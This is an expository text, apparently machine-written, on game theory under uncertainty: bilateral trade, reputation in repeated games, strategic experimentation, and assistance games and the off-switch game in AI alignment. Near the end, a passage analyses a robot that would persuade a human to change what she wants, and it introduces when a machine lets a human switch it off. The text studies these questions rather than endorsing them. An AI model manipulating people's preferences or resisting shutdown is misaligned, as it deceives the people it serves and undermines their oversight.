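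### Why no rules can capture every gain

Myerson and Satterthwaite's general theorem applies when the buyer's and seller's values are independent, each can fall anywhere in some interval, and the two intervals overlap. Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can produce every worthwhile trade without outside money if each side, whatever its value, must expect to gain.

The theorem covers every possible procedure because of the *revelation principle*. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a mediator could ask both sides for their values and then play their equilibrium strategies for them. Neither would gain by lying to the mediator, because that would amount to choosing a different strategy in the original game, and in equilibrium neither side gains by doing so. So it is enough to study procedures in which both sides report honestly.

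Suppose a mediator arranges a sale whenever Ben values the piano more than Ana does. If Ben values it at b, he buys with probability b. If he valued it slightly more, at b + ε, he could still report b, get the same terms, and gain an extra ε whenever he bought. To keep him honest, the mediator must therefore raise his expected gain by at least εb. Adding up these increases from a value of zero, Ben must expect to gain at least b²/2, which averages 1/6 over all his possible values. By the same argument, Ana must expect at least (1 − s)²/2, which also averages 1/6. Together they must receive at least 1/3 on average, but trade creates only 1/6.

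An outsider would have to provide the other 1/6. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, Ben pays s for the piano and Ana receives b, so neither can improve the price by lying. Each gains b − s, and the outsider pays the difference between the two prices.

The result depends on values that vary continuously. Myerson and Satterthwaite give the example of a seller whose value is 1 or 4 and a buyer whose value is 0 or 3, each equally likely. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile trade. But if every value in both ranges has even a small probability density, full efficiency is impossible again.

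### Signing before the values are known

Now suppose Ana and Ben can sign a binding contract today and will learn their values next month, after Ana moves house and Ben has his first lessons. In Harsanyi's games, the draw of types was often only a metaphor, but here Ana and Ben actually don't know their own values when they sign.

Next month Ben and the seller will report their values for the piano, and Ben will get it if his report is higher. Each side's payment will reflect the average effect of its report on the other. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed how such a contract can be fully efficient.

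Ben's report of b takes the piano from Ana whenever s is below b. This costs her ∫₀ᵇ s ds = b²/2 on average, so Ben pays her that amount. Ana's report of s gives Ben the piano whenever b is above s. This is worth (1 − s²)/2 to him on average, so he pays her that amount too. To divide the gains equally, Ana pays back a fixed ¼. In total, Ben pays

$$\tfrac14+\tfrac12\,(b^2-s^2).$$

He pays this amount whether or not he gets the piano, and if it is negative, Ana pays him. If he reports r instead of b, he gets the piano with probability r. Leaving out the parts he can't affect, his expected payoff is br − r²/2, which is highest when r equals b. If Ana reports r, she keeps the piano with probability r, and her expected payoff is likewise sr − r²/2, which is highest when r equals s. Both therefore do best by reporting honestly. No money goes to or comes from anyone else, and each expects to gain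 1/12 when they sign.

Full efficiency is now possible because each side needs to expect a gain only on average, not for every value it might turn out to have. Once Ben knows b, he expects a gain of b²/2 − 1/12, which is negative if b is below about 0.41. Once Ana knows s, she expects a loss if s is above about 0.59. Myerson and Satterthwaite point out that someone who already knows their preferences may refuse such a contract for this reason. If b is 0.2 and s is 0.6, Ben pays 0.09 and gets nothing. If he could cancel after learning b, the theorem would apply again and full efficiency would be impossible.

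### How much ignorance helps

If neither ever learns their value, both expect the piano to be worth ½. They can easily agree on a price of ½, but the sale produces no gain on average. If Ben's value averaged 0.6, they would always agree on a price of 0.55 and gain 0.1 between them on average. *Interdependent Bilateral Trade* (2025) uses a midpoint price like this in a model where neither side's information affects its own value. With that price, the final owner's value for the item is on average no less than half the average under the best possible allocation. Without any learning, the piano is worth ½ to its final owner on average, compared with ⅔ if it always goes to the person who values it more.

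Ignorance therefore makes agreement easier, but someone has to learn the values later for the piano to reach the right person. Learning a little before bargaining can also be better than learning everything. Suppose that before bargaining, Ben finds out only whether b is above ⅓, and Ana only whether s is below ⅔. Ben's estimate becomes ⅔ or 1/6, and Ana's becomes ⅓ or 5/6. At a price of ½, they both want to trade when his estimate is ⅔ and hers is ⅓. This happens with probability 4/9, and the trade then gains ⅓ on average, so the expected gain is 4/27, which is more than the 9/64 they can get when each knows their own value exactly.

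| What each side knows about its own value | Best expected gain, or gain in the example |
|---|---|
| The exact value before agreeing | 9/64 ≈ 0.141 |
| Only a rough estimate before agreeing | 4/27 ≈ 0.148 |
| Nothing before agreeing, the exact value afterwards | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 |
| Nothing at any time | 0 |

*Optimal information structures in bilateral trade* (Schottmüller, 2023) finds the combination of information and trading rules that produces the largest gain. When each side has two possible values, the best combination achieves more than 95% of the full gain, while the best rules without control over information may achieve less than 90%. Both sides must be unable to learn more before they agree, because Ben would otherwise be tempted to do so.

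### Information that arrives too early

In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) showed that public information can prevent agreements that everyone would have wanted. His traders know their tastes but are unsure how much they will own.

Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely. Ana's farm will produce nine sacks of corn in a wet year and one in a dry year, while Ben's will do the opposite. Each farmer's utility is the square root of the number of sacks, so both dislike risk. If they agree to share the harvest equally, each is certain to get five sacks, for a utility of √5, or about 2.24. If a reliable forecast comes out before they agree, the farmer who expects nine sacks has no reason to share. Each farmer's expected utility before the forecast is then ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2, the same as the utility of four sacks. Each would therefore give up as much as one sack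 to delay the forecast until after they agree.

The forecast does no harm if it comes out after they have agreed to share. It may be worth having beforehand if they can use it to choose a better crop. Hirshleifer notes that the gains from redirecting production have to be weighed against the extra risk.

Ana and Ben are risk-neutral, so they don't need insurance when they bargain over the piano, but early information can still reduce their combined gain. Suppose Ben learns b before signing the d'Aspremont–Gérard-Varet contract, and Ana doesn't suspect it. He then signs only if b is above 0.41, which raises his expected gain from 0.083 to 0.106 but lowers hers from 0.083 to 0.049. Good's theorem still holds for Ben, who gains from the free information, but it doesn't apply to Ana's gain or their combined gain.

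### The arborist and the baker

Ana and Ben learned how much they valued one thing. People can also discover that they were bargaining over several things at once. London and Mohseni give the example of an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange. At first each assumes that a larger share for one means a loss for the other. On reflection, the arborist realises that she mainly wants the seeds, to grow more trees, and the baker realises that he mainly wants the rind, for his pastries. Giving her the seeds and him the rind is better for both than cutting the orange in half.

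In their model, an agent takes an act A, such as dividing the orange, and considers two ways of carrying it out. She does not yet know the utilities u₁ and u₂ that she will assign to them, or the probability q that A would have turned out to be the first. Their *refinement reflection principle* requires that

$$U_0(A)=E[\,q\,u_1+(1-q)\,u_2\,].$$

Her present valuation of A must equal the valuation she expects to have after reflection, because if she expected to value A more, she should already value it more.

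London and Mohseni prove that free reflection of this kind always has positive expected value if she thinks u₁ and u₂ may differ. Suppose the arborist values half an orange at 5. She believes one way of dividing the orange will turn out to be worth 8 to her and the other 2, but she doesn't know which. The average is 5, but after reflecting she can choose the one worth 8. She may also find an option that is better by every standard she cares about, and then she doesn't need a common unit to compare those standards.

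The gain from reflection is always positive because reflection gives the agent more options to choose from, whereas Good's theorem allows a free observation to be worth nothing. To get this gain, she must be able to control which version of the act she performs. For example, realising that ripe oranges are worth more to her than unripe ones does not let her make an unripe orange ripe. If reflection has a downside and each round is worth less than the one before, she should stop when the downside of the next round would outweigh its benefit.

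### Can reflection end a conflict?

In a *zero-sum game*, one player's gain always equals the other's loss. London and Mohseni consider such a game with two acts for each player and a single equilibrium in which both players randomise. One player then divides one of her acts into two versions. Because of the reflection principle, the changes in the payoffs average zero. But if both players prefer the same version, the other version is no longer played. London and Mohseni conclude that the players' combined payoff in the best equilibrium will be above zero on average, as long as the changes in the two players' payoffs are not perfectly opposed. Chess and poker fail this condition because their rules keep the players' interests opposed.

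An example shows that this condition is too weak. Ana and Ben each show heads or tails. Ben pays Ana 1 if their coins match, and she pays him 1 if they don't, so both expect 0 in equilibrium. Ana then notices two ways of showing heads. She likes one by 0.2 more than she had assumed and the other by 0.2 less, so she never uses the second. In the new equilibrium, she expects 0.1. Ben also likes one of Ana's two ways of showing heads by 0.4 more than he had assumed and the other by 0.4 less. He expects 0.2 if he and Ana prefer the same way and −0.2 if they don't.

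If Ana and Ben are equally likely to agree or disagree, Ben's average stays at 0 and the combined payoff rises to 0.1, consistent with the theorem, but Ana's reflection still makes Ben worse off half the time. If they agree only one time in five, his average falls to −0.12 and the combined payoff to −0.02, even though their preferences are not perfectly opposed. London and Mohseni exclude this case in their proof by assuming that the changes in the players' payoffs are not negatively correlated. They also assume that the two versions look the same before the player reflects. Neither condition is in the statement of the theorem.

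The coin game has only one equilibrium, but a more complicated refined game may have several. London and Mohseni measure welfare at the equilibrium with the highest combined payoff. The players may not reach that equilibrium, and one of them may prefer a different one.

London and Mohseni make a stronger claim about bargaining, where they argue that reflection raises both parties' expected payoffs. They use the *Nash bargaining solution*, which chooses the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over having no agreement. If the arborist turns out to care only about seeds and the baker only about rind, each can get all of what they want instead of half. London and Mohseni conclude that both parties expect to gain from reflection whenever they may turn out to care about the parts in different proportions.

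A party's Nash payoff can fall when more agreements become possible, but the proof assumes that it can't. Suppose rind is useful in proportion to the amount, while a single seed is as good as many. The baker gives half the weight to rind and half to seeds. The arborist will discover that rind has ⅔ of the weight for her, with probability ¾, or none, with probability ¼.

Before they reflect, they split the orange equally, and each expects ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾. If she turns out to want rind, the Nash solution gives her ¾ of it, and his payoff falls to ⅝. If she doesn't, he gets all the rind and his payoff is 1. On average he gets 23/32, slightly less than ¾. The theorem requires smoother utility functions than these, but functions very close to them give the same result.

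London and Mohseni also assume that both parties know what each has discovered. If only the arborist knows that she wants just the seeds, she may pretend to want the rind too and ask the baker for something in return for giving it up. By reflecting, she would then discover a better agreement but also gain a reason to misrepresent her values, as Ana did when she asked too much for the piano.

### The impartial observer

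Adding up two players' payoffs, as London and Mohseni do, requires a common unit for their utilities. Harsanyi argued that one could make such comparisons by treating other people's preferences as uncertainty about one's own. His *impartial observer* imagines having an equal chance of being each of the n people in a society, with that person's circumstances and tastes. If u_i(x) is how good outcome x is for person i, the observer's expected utility is

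$$W(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i(x).$$

The observer should therefore choose the outcome with the highest average utility. If the piano is worth 0.8 to Ben and 0.6 to Ana, an observer who might be either of them prefers that Ben have it, because the average utility is then 0.4 rather than 0.3. When Ana signed the contract early, she did not know how much she would value the piano, but she knew she would be the seller, whereas the observer does not know whether she will be the buyer or the seller.

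Harsanyi treats the chance of being Ben like any other risk. *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem* (2009) distinguishes this imaginary lottery over identities from the real risks people face in their lives. An observer who makes this distinction can give some weight to fairness instead of simply averaging people's utilities.

The observer also needs to know whether being Ben with the piano is better than being Ana with it. Harsanyi thought that everyone would ultimately rank such possibilities in the same way. People's preferences have causes, such as their upbringing, and anyone with exactly the same causes would have the same preferences. A complete psychological theory could therefore describe everyone's preferences with one function that takes those causes as inputs.

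Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, objects that this function would not describe a single ranking that everyone shares. Imagine that people care more about comfort, c, and less about excitement, e, as their age t increases. Either of these functions describes their preferences at every age:

$$U=\frac{t}{100}\log c+\Bigl(1-\frac{t}{100}\Bigr)\log e,\qquad V=\log c+\Bigl(\frac{100}{t}-1\Bigr)\log e.$$

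For someone with 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, U is higher at age 60 than at 30, but V is lower. We can't use either function to determine whether it is better to be old, because each combines a separate ranking for every age. Similarly, a function that includes the causes of Ana's and Ben's preferences can describe both people correctly without showing whose life is better.

Broome finds a reply in the work of Harsanyi and the economist Kenneth Arrow, and it does not depend on the causes of preferences. If the observer took on all of Ben's characteristics, nothing of her own personality would remain. His life would therefore be exactly as good for her as it is for Ben, no matter who imagines it. Rational observers with full information should then agree.

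Broome accepts that the value of Ben's life does not depend on who imagines living it, but denies that rational observers must rank every pair of lives the same way. He prefers an academic's life to a financial adviser's because he values contributing to knowledge. A financial adviser may value wealth more and prefer her own life, and neither of them need be irrational or misinformed. Harsanyi's reply is more convincing if a good life consists of one thing, such as enjoyment, because the observer could then compare Ana's enjoyment of the piano directly with Ben's. If a good life consists of several things that reasonable people weigh differently, the observer can't learn which weights to use by imagining herself as each person.

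## Partners who meet repeatedly

Ana and Ben bargained over the piano once, so neither had to think about what the other would remember. People who work together for years can learn from each other's past behaviour, and each knows that the other will remember what they do. How this affects their behaviour depends on whether each partner is uncertain about the other's payoffs or about their own.

### Ten months at a market stall

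Suppose Ana and Ben run a market stall together for ten months. Each month, each of them either works or shirks, without seeing the other's choice. If both work, each gains 3, and if both shirk, neither gains anything. If only one of them works, the worker loses 1 and the shirker gains 4. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each does better by shirking, whatever the other does, but both are better off if both work than if both shirk.

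Suppose that both partners are selfish and that this is common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on. They will shirk in the tenth and last month, because neither can retaliate afterwards. In the ninth month, neither can change what will happen in the tenth, so they shirk then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, so they earn nothing, although they could have earned 30 each.

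Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that a little doubt about one partner can change this outcome. Suppose Ana assigns probability q to Ben being a *tit-for-tat* player, who works in the first month and then copies what Ana did the month before, and probability 1 − q to Ben being selfish. Ben knows which he is, and both know that Ana is selfish.

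If q is 0.3, there is an equilibrium in which both work for the first eight months, even if Ben is selfish. We can check this by working backward from the last month, the tenth, when Ana and a selfish Ben both shirk. A selfish Ben also shirks in the ninth month, because Ana will shirk in the tenth whatever he does, so his reputation no longer benefits him. Ana still works in the ninth month. If Ben is a tit-for-tat player, she gains 3 that month and 4 by shirking in the tenth, and if he is selfish she loses 1, so she expects 0.3 × 7 − 0.7 = 1.4. If she shirked in the ninth month, she would expect only 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 and would get nothing in the tenth. Working in the ninth month is better for her whenever q is above 1/4.

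In the eighth month a selfish Ben could gain 4 by shirking, but Ana would then know that he is selfish and would never work again. If he works, he gains 3 now and 4 in the ninth month. In earlier months he has even more to lose by shirking. He therefore imitates a tit-for-tat player for eight months and earns 28 in total, whereas shirking in the first month would have earned him 4. Ana expects to earn 25.4. The eight good months do not make her more confident that Ben is a tit-for-tat player, because a selfish Ben would have behaved the same.

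### How small the doubt can be

In a long enough partnership, any positive q is enough. If n rounds remain and Ana worked in the last one, she could work until Ben first shirks and then shirk in every later round. She would earn 3n if he is a tit-for-tat player and lose at most 1 if he isn't, so in equilibrium she must expect at least 3qn − 1. A selfish Ben who played tit-for-tat to the end would earn at most 5 less than Ana, because tit-for-tat leaves at most one of her acts of shirking unanswered. The value of his reputation therefore also grows with n, while exposing himself as selfish never gains him more than 4.

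Kreps and colleagues combine these bounds and find that when q is only 1%, a selfish Ben keeps imitating a tit-for-tat player as long as more than 402 rounds remain. The number of rounds in which either partner shirks has an upper limit that depends on q and the payoffs, but not on the length of the partnership. The true number may be far below this limit. In one of their examples, the bound allows shirking in the last ten rounds even if Ana is certain that Ben plays tit-for-tat, but she would actually shirk only in the last round.

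Cooperation can survive even if Ana knows that Ben is selfish, as long as he thinks she may not know. He will still imitate a tit-for-tat player in the hope of deceiving her, and she will act as if she were deceived, because she gains from his work too. Cooperation can even survive if Ben knows that she knows, as long as she is unsure whether he knows this. Higher-order expectations like these led Harsanyi to introduce types.

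The kind of preference that Ana considers possible matters more than how likely she thinks it is. No set of payoffs for a single round would make Ben play tit-for-tat, because he would have to care about how his actions match Ana's earlier ones. A simpler possibility is that Ben enjoys working when Ana works, and so prefers it to shirking. If Ana thinks Ben may be like this but everyone knows that she is selfish, both shirk throughout. If each thinks the other may be like this, they can again cooperate until the last few rounds. But there is also an equilibrium in which neither ever works, because each works only when expecting the other to.

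### Playing against a possible program

People often cooperate for a while in repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a known end. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Andreoni and Miller, 1993) tested whether reputation explains this by changing what participants could believe about their partners. Participants played a series of ten-round games. In one group they kept the same partner for all ten rounds, and in another they changed partners every round, so they could not build a reputation. Two more groups kept their partners but knew that a computer program playing tit-for-tat might take a partner's place, with a 50% chance in one group and a 0.1% chance in the other.

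Participants who kept their partners cooperated more than those who kept changing them, and cooperation lasted longest among those with a 50% chance of meeting the program. Andreoni and Miller conclude that the results strongly support the reputation model. But some people also cooperated with partners they would not meet again, which reputation cannot explain. Andreoni and Miller attribute this to "homemade altruism", a tendency to cooperate that people brought to the laboratory. So the experimenters controlled only part of q, because participants could also suspect a human partner of being cooperative. The suspicion was reasonable, since *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* suggests that people's beliefs about how likely an opponent was to be altruistic may have been accurate.

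Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker found that people planned to defect earlier as they gained experience, which suggests that they were learning to reason backwards from the last round. Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) point out that this result comes from a single set of parameters, and that Selten and Stoecker left open whether cooperation would eventually disappear. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that cooperation can arise when the number of rounds is very nearly, but not quite, common knowledge, so cooperation in such games does not prove that the players doubt each other's preferences.

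### When neither partner knows what the work will pay

Now suppose Ana and Ben are songwriters with the same audience. Writing jingles pays each of them 1 a year. They could instead write songs in a new style, but neither knows whether the public will like it. If the public does, a person who writes in that style full time has a hit once every ten years on average. A hit is worth 20, so the average income is 2 a year. If the public doesn't like the style, nobody ever has a hit. Each can see what the other writes and how it sells.

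Economists call this *strategic experimentation*. Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris analysed it in 1999 with payoffs that fluctuate continuously, so good and bad news both arrive gradually. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) uses the simpler form of the songwriters' problem, in which the first success settles the question for everyone. Until then, every month without a hit makes both partners more pessimistic.

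Let p be the probability that the style is good, and suppose that Ana discounts future income at 10% a year. Writing in the new style costs her 1 − 2p a year in expected income. It also gives her a 0.1p chance each year of a hit, after which she can earn 2 a year for ever instead of 1. The extra income is worth 10 at her discount rate, so the chance of a hit is worth p a year to her. If she works alone, she should give up when p falls to 1/3, where 1 − 2p equals p. But Ben can also switch to the new style after she has a hit. If they wanted to maximise their joint income, they would count the benefit to both, and she would give up only when p fell to 1/4, where 1 − 2p equals 2p.

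In general, let s be the safe income, g the average income from a good new style, λ the rate at which a good style produces hits, r the discount rate, and μ = r/λ. The cut-off for N partners who maximise their joint income is

$$p_N^*=\frac{\mu s}{(\mu+N)(g-s)+\mu s},$$

and setting N to 1 gives the cut-off for someone working alone.

| Who decides | Cut-off belief | In the example |
|---|---|---|
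| Someone who ignores the future | s/g | 50% |
| One person working alone | p*₁ | 33% |
| Two partners in the symmetric equilibrium | p*₁ | 33%, with less effort below 46% |
| Two partners maximising joint income | p*₂ | 25% |

In the symmetric equilibrium, each partner wants the other to do the experimenting. Both write full time in the new style while p is above 46%. Below that, each spends only part of the time on it, and that share falls towards zero as p approaches 33%. At 40%, each spends only about 14% of the time on the new style, although their joint income would be highest if both worked on it full time.

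If they start at 50% and the style is good, they have a one-in-two chance of never finding out, compared with one in three if they maximised their joint payoff. Without a hit, the pair put in 6.9 years of full-time work between them, compared with 11 years at the joint optimum. Ana alone would also have put in 6.9 years, so adding a partner does not increase total experimentation.

Taking turns helps somewhat. Keller and colleagues find equilibria in which one partner experiments while the other waits, and then they swap. If they swap only finitely many times, the last partner to experiment stops at a belief of 33%, as she would alone. If they swap infinitely often, with shorter and shorter turns, the total amount of experimentation can get close to the efficient level, but it still happens too slowly. There is no equilibrium in which each partner experiments above some fixed belief and stops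 below it.

That result depends on the partners being alike. Das, Klein and Schmid (2024) let the partners' safe incomes differ and find that an equilibrium with simple cut-offs exists when the difference is large enough. The partner with the higher safe income experiments less, which may help explain why new technologies often come from start-ups rather than from market leaders.

A partner can also be a reason to experiment more. If Ana's results make Ben more optimistic, he may run more trials that she can learn from. Bolton and Harris called this the encouragement effect. It does not occur with the songwriters, because Ana learns everything she needs from one hit and has no use for Ben's later trials. In *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, Keller and Rady (2010) study a version in which even a bad style may occasionally produce a hit. A single hit is then encouraging but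 not conclusive, and the effect appears in every equilibrium of the kind they consider.

Free-riding arises here because the evidence is a public good. Ana cannot learn whether the style works without Ben learning it too. She also has nothing to hide from him, since he learns nothing new from her decision to try the style. At the market stall, the evidence about Ben was his own conduct, and a selfish Ben could make it uninformative by working whenever a tit-for-tat player would. The songwriters can produce more or less evidence, but they can't change how likely a hit is if the style is good.

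### Doubt about the other, with no fixed end

According to the *folk theorem*, if a partnership has no fixed end and everyone knows everyone's payoffs, very patient partners can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than their *minmax*, the lowest payoff the other could force on them. Each partner cooperates because the other would respond to a lapse with a long punishment. Cooperation is harder to sustain when payoffs are uncertain, because the partners may not know what would count as a punishment or how much each needs to get.

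In the simplest case, only one partner is unsure of the other's payoffs, and he knows his own. In *Non-Zero-Sum 2-Person Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Known-Own Payoffs*, Shalev (1994) characterised the equilibrium payoffs for partners who do not discount the future and proved that an equilibrium exists. Pęski notes that these are the same payoffs that partners who discount the future can reach in equilibria where they reveal all their private information at once.

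Hörner and Lovo (2009), in *Belief-Free Equilibria in Games with Incomplete Information*, ask when partners can cooperate without relying on particular beliefs about each other. In a *belief-free* equilibrium, each partner's strategy is a best reply whatever the other's type. The payoffs must give every type at least its minmax, and no type may gain by imitating another. Patient partners can achieve any payoffs that strictly satisfy these conditions. If only one partner is unsure of the other's type and he knows his own payoffs, some payoffs always meet the conditions, because he can secure his minmax without knowing that type. If his own payoffs depend on the other's type, there may be no payoffs that meet them.

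Knowing one's own payoffs is not enough when each partner is unsure of the other's. One of Hörner and Lovo's examples fits two friends who eat out every week. Ana prefers the spicy restaurant and Ben the mild one, and each may be flexible or stubborn. A flexible person gains 3 from meeting at their own favourite, 1 from meeting at the other's and nothing from eating alone. A stubborn person gains about 1 from eating at their favourite, with or without company, and nothing anywhere else.

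If Ana is stubborn and Ben is flexible, she must nearly always eat at the spicy restaurant. Ben can guarantee himself an average of 3/4 by choosing at random, so in equilibrium he must meet her there on at least about three nights in four. A flexible Ana could pretend to be stubborn and get at least about 9/4 the same way, and Ben could do the same at the mild restaurant. If both are flexible, an equilibrium must therefore give each of them at least about 9/4, or 4.5 together. But their combined payoff from a dinner is never more than 4, so no belief-free equilibrium exists, and any equilibrium they reach must depend on how likely each thinks the other is to be stubborn.

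The possible payoffs also depend on the partners' relative patience. *Some asymptotic results in discounted repeated games of one-sided incomplete information* (2003), by Martin Cripps and Jonathan Thomas, shows that if the partner with private information is far more patient than the other, his possible payoffs are essentially those that Shalev found without discounting. If they are equally patient, the range of equilibrium payoffs can be much wider, so a small doubt about him does less to narrow down how the partnership will go.

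### Shared doubt, with no fixed end

Partners who are equally ignorant of the payoffs have no types to reveal or imitate. *A Partial Folk Theorem for Games with Unknown Payoff Distributions* (Wiseman, 2005) assumes that they see each other's actions and that whatever they learn about the payoffs is public. The target for each possible set of payoffs can be any feasible outcome that gives each partner at least their minmax. Sufficiently patient partners then have an equilibrium in which they experiment, learn the true payoffs and come close to the corresponding target.

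The two friends would have an easier time if neither knew at first who was stubborn and their dinners gradually revealed it to both of them at once. Neither could then pretend to be stubborn, because the other would have the same evidence. If both turned out to be flexible, they could alternate between the restaurants and average 2 each.

Wiseman's result is consistent with the songwriters' free-riding because the two rest on different assumptions. Keller and colleagues hold the discount rate fixed and let strategies depend only on the current belief about the new style, so Ben can't punish Ana for having left the experimenting to him. Very patient partners who remember the past can threaten to stop cooperating with anyone who doesn't do their share.

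Such threats require the partners to recognise shirking. *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2010) studies partners who see only the results of each other's efforts. It looks for strategies that remain an equilibrium whatever the true payoffs are. In one example, the partners face a prisoner's dilemma but don't know which of two actions counts as working. They learn which one from the first round and can cooperate from then on.

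In another example, the partners don't know how productive one partner's effort is. Suppose Ben's work raises the chance of a good month by 40 percentage points if he is productive and by 20 if he isn't. An unproductive Ben who always works then produces the same pattern of results as a productive Ben who works half the time, so a punishment severe enough to deter shirking may also fall on an unproductive Ben who always works. Fudenberg and Yamamoto show that these equilibria can fall well short of efficiency however patient the partners are, even though the folk theorem would hold if the partners knew Ben's productivity. This problem doesn't arise in every such partnership. If the partners know that one of them is more productive in a particular way but not which one, the results can still distinguish shirking from low ability.

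The partners may also learn separately. *A partial folk theorem for games with private learning* (Wiseman, 2012) shows that a similar folk theorem still holds when each partner sees only their own earnings and a noisy public signal about the true payoffs. *Individual Learning and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games* (Yamamoto, 2012) shows that even when neither partner sees what the other has learned, there are robust equilibria in which they eventually do as well as if they both knew the true payoffs and played a belief-free equilibrium. But while they are learning, each again knows something the other doesn't. If Ana has privately discovered that a project pays badly, she has to consider that her next choice may reveal this to Ben when she decides whether to keep working.

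## A machine whose goal is a human's unknown utility

When Ana ordered dinner for Ben, her payoff depended on his tastes, which she didn't know. Some AI researchers propose building machines that are always in this position. Such a machine would have no tastes of its own and would try to maximise a human's utility function while being unsure what that function is.

### Assistance games

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a person's goals from her behaviour, usually by assuming that she pursues them as efficiently as she can. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two problems with building a helpful robot this way. First, a robot that learned someone's desire for coffee by watching her every morning, and simply adopted it, would want coffee for itself. Second, she would teach the robot more by explaining the steps and showing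 it where she keeps the spare supplies than by making coffee efficiently.

They proposed a game between a human and a robot instead, which later authors treat as a kind of *assistance game*. At the start, a lottery with known probabilities draws the state of the world, s, and the human's payoff parameter, θ. Both players see s, but only the human sees θ. In each round, the human takes an action a^H and the robot an action a^R, and both receive the same reward,

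$$R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta).$$

They then see each other's actions, and the world moves to a new state, but θ stays the same. Both try to maximize the total reward, perhaps with less weight on later rounds. In Harsanyi's terms, θ is the human's type. The human knows her own payoffs, but the robot does not know its own, because they depend on her type.

In one example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. If the human considered only her own two items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But the robot would then infer that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 and gets the robot to make 50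 of each, worth 50. In equilibrium, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. The human teaches and the robot learns because they share a payoff, although neither is rewarded for the teaching or learning itself.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn values of θ. The robot earned more reward when the simulated human chose routes that taught it about θ than when she chose the best routes for herself. It did best when it expected her to be good at the task but not perfect. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from her route, while one that expects perfection can't tell apart the many values of θ that have the same best route. Because the human was simulated, the results don't show how well real people would teach such a robot.

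### One decision-maker with a hidden state

The best strategy for each player depends on the other's, which could make the game very hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that one can replace the two players with a single coordinator who sees everything except θ. The coordinator faces a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a problem in which one agent acts repeatedly in a world whose state it cannot fully see. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) sets out its three parts:

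- The hidden state is the state of the world together with θ.
- The coordinator's action is a rule that tells the human what to do for each value of θ, together with one act for the robot.
- The observation is the human's last act.

In the office-supplies game, the coordinator tells the human to make two staples if θ is below 41/92, two paperclips if it is above 51/92, and one of each in between. If the human makes one of each, the coordinator learns that θ is in the middle range. The coordinator needs the rule to draw this inference because it gives the likelihood of each act given θ.

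The reduction works because θ is the only thing one player knows and the other does not. If both players had private observations in every round, the hidden state would have to include each player's whole history. Here the robot needs to track only the state of the world and its probabilities for θ. The human can work out those probabilities too, because she has seen everything the robot has seen. This avoids the endless beliefs about beliefs that led Harsanyi to introduce types.

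The coordinator's problem can still be large. With three possible acts and ten values of θ, the coordinator must choose among 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules for the human in each round. The reduction also assumes that the human and the robot can agree on their strategies before she learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that this is infeasible in reality, and leave open how the two would coordinate.

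### Known goal or unknown goal

We can describe the robot in two ways. We can say that it has a known goal, to do what is best for the human, and that θ is an unknown fact about her. Or we can say that the robot doesn't know its goal, and that the human's behaviour is evidence about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the first description when they give the robot "the fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human". In their work on off switches, they prefer to call the robot uncertain about its objective.

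Write U(x, θ) for the known goal, where x is an outcome, and u_θ(x) for the candidate goals. If U(x, θ) = u_θ(x) for every x and θ, then after any evidence e,

$$\sum_\theta p(\theta\mid e)\,U(x,\theta)=\sum_\theta p(\theta\mid e)\,u_\theta(x).$$

The two descriptions therefore lead to the same acts, as long as they use the same initial probabilities and likelihoods. Ana could say that she wants Ben to enjoy his dinner but doesn't know whether he likes chilli, or that she doesn't know which dish she should want him to have. Either way, she orders the same dish, and an honest answer from Ben about chilli helps her equally.

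The second description is easier to get wrong, because a designer can make a machine uncertain about its goal without making the human's behaviour evidence about that goal. A list of candidate goals also needs a common unit, as Ana's two possible tastes did. The first description needs one too, but this is harder to notice because whoever writes down U has already chosen the unit.

The descriptions can also imply different behavior if the robot can change what the human wants. Suppose it can persuade the office worker with θ = 0.49 that paperclips are worthless. If its known goal is to give her whatever she wants at the end, it should persuade her, because 90 staples will then be worth 90. If its unknown goal is given by her original θ, those staples are still worth only 45.9, and it gains nothing by persuading her. This question doesn't arise in the assistance game because θ is fixed.

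### The off-switch game

Suppose a machine is about to book a trip for Ana that she can't cancel. The trip is worth 10 to her if she would enjoy it and −10 if she wouldn't. The machine assigns a probability of 0.6 to her enjoying it. It can book the trip at once, ask Ana first or switch itself off. If it asks, she can let it go ahead or switch it off.

This is a case of the *off-switch game*, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues used in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) to study when a machine would let a human stop it. Let U be the proposed action's value to the human. She knows U, but the machine has only a probability distribution over it. Both get the following payoffs.

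| | Human would switch it off | Human would let it act |
|---|---|---|
| Machine acts at once | U | U |
| Machine asks first | 0 | U |
| Machine switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

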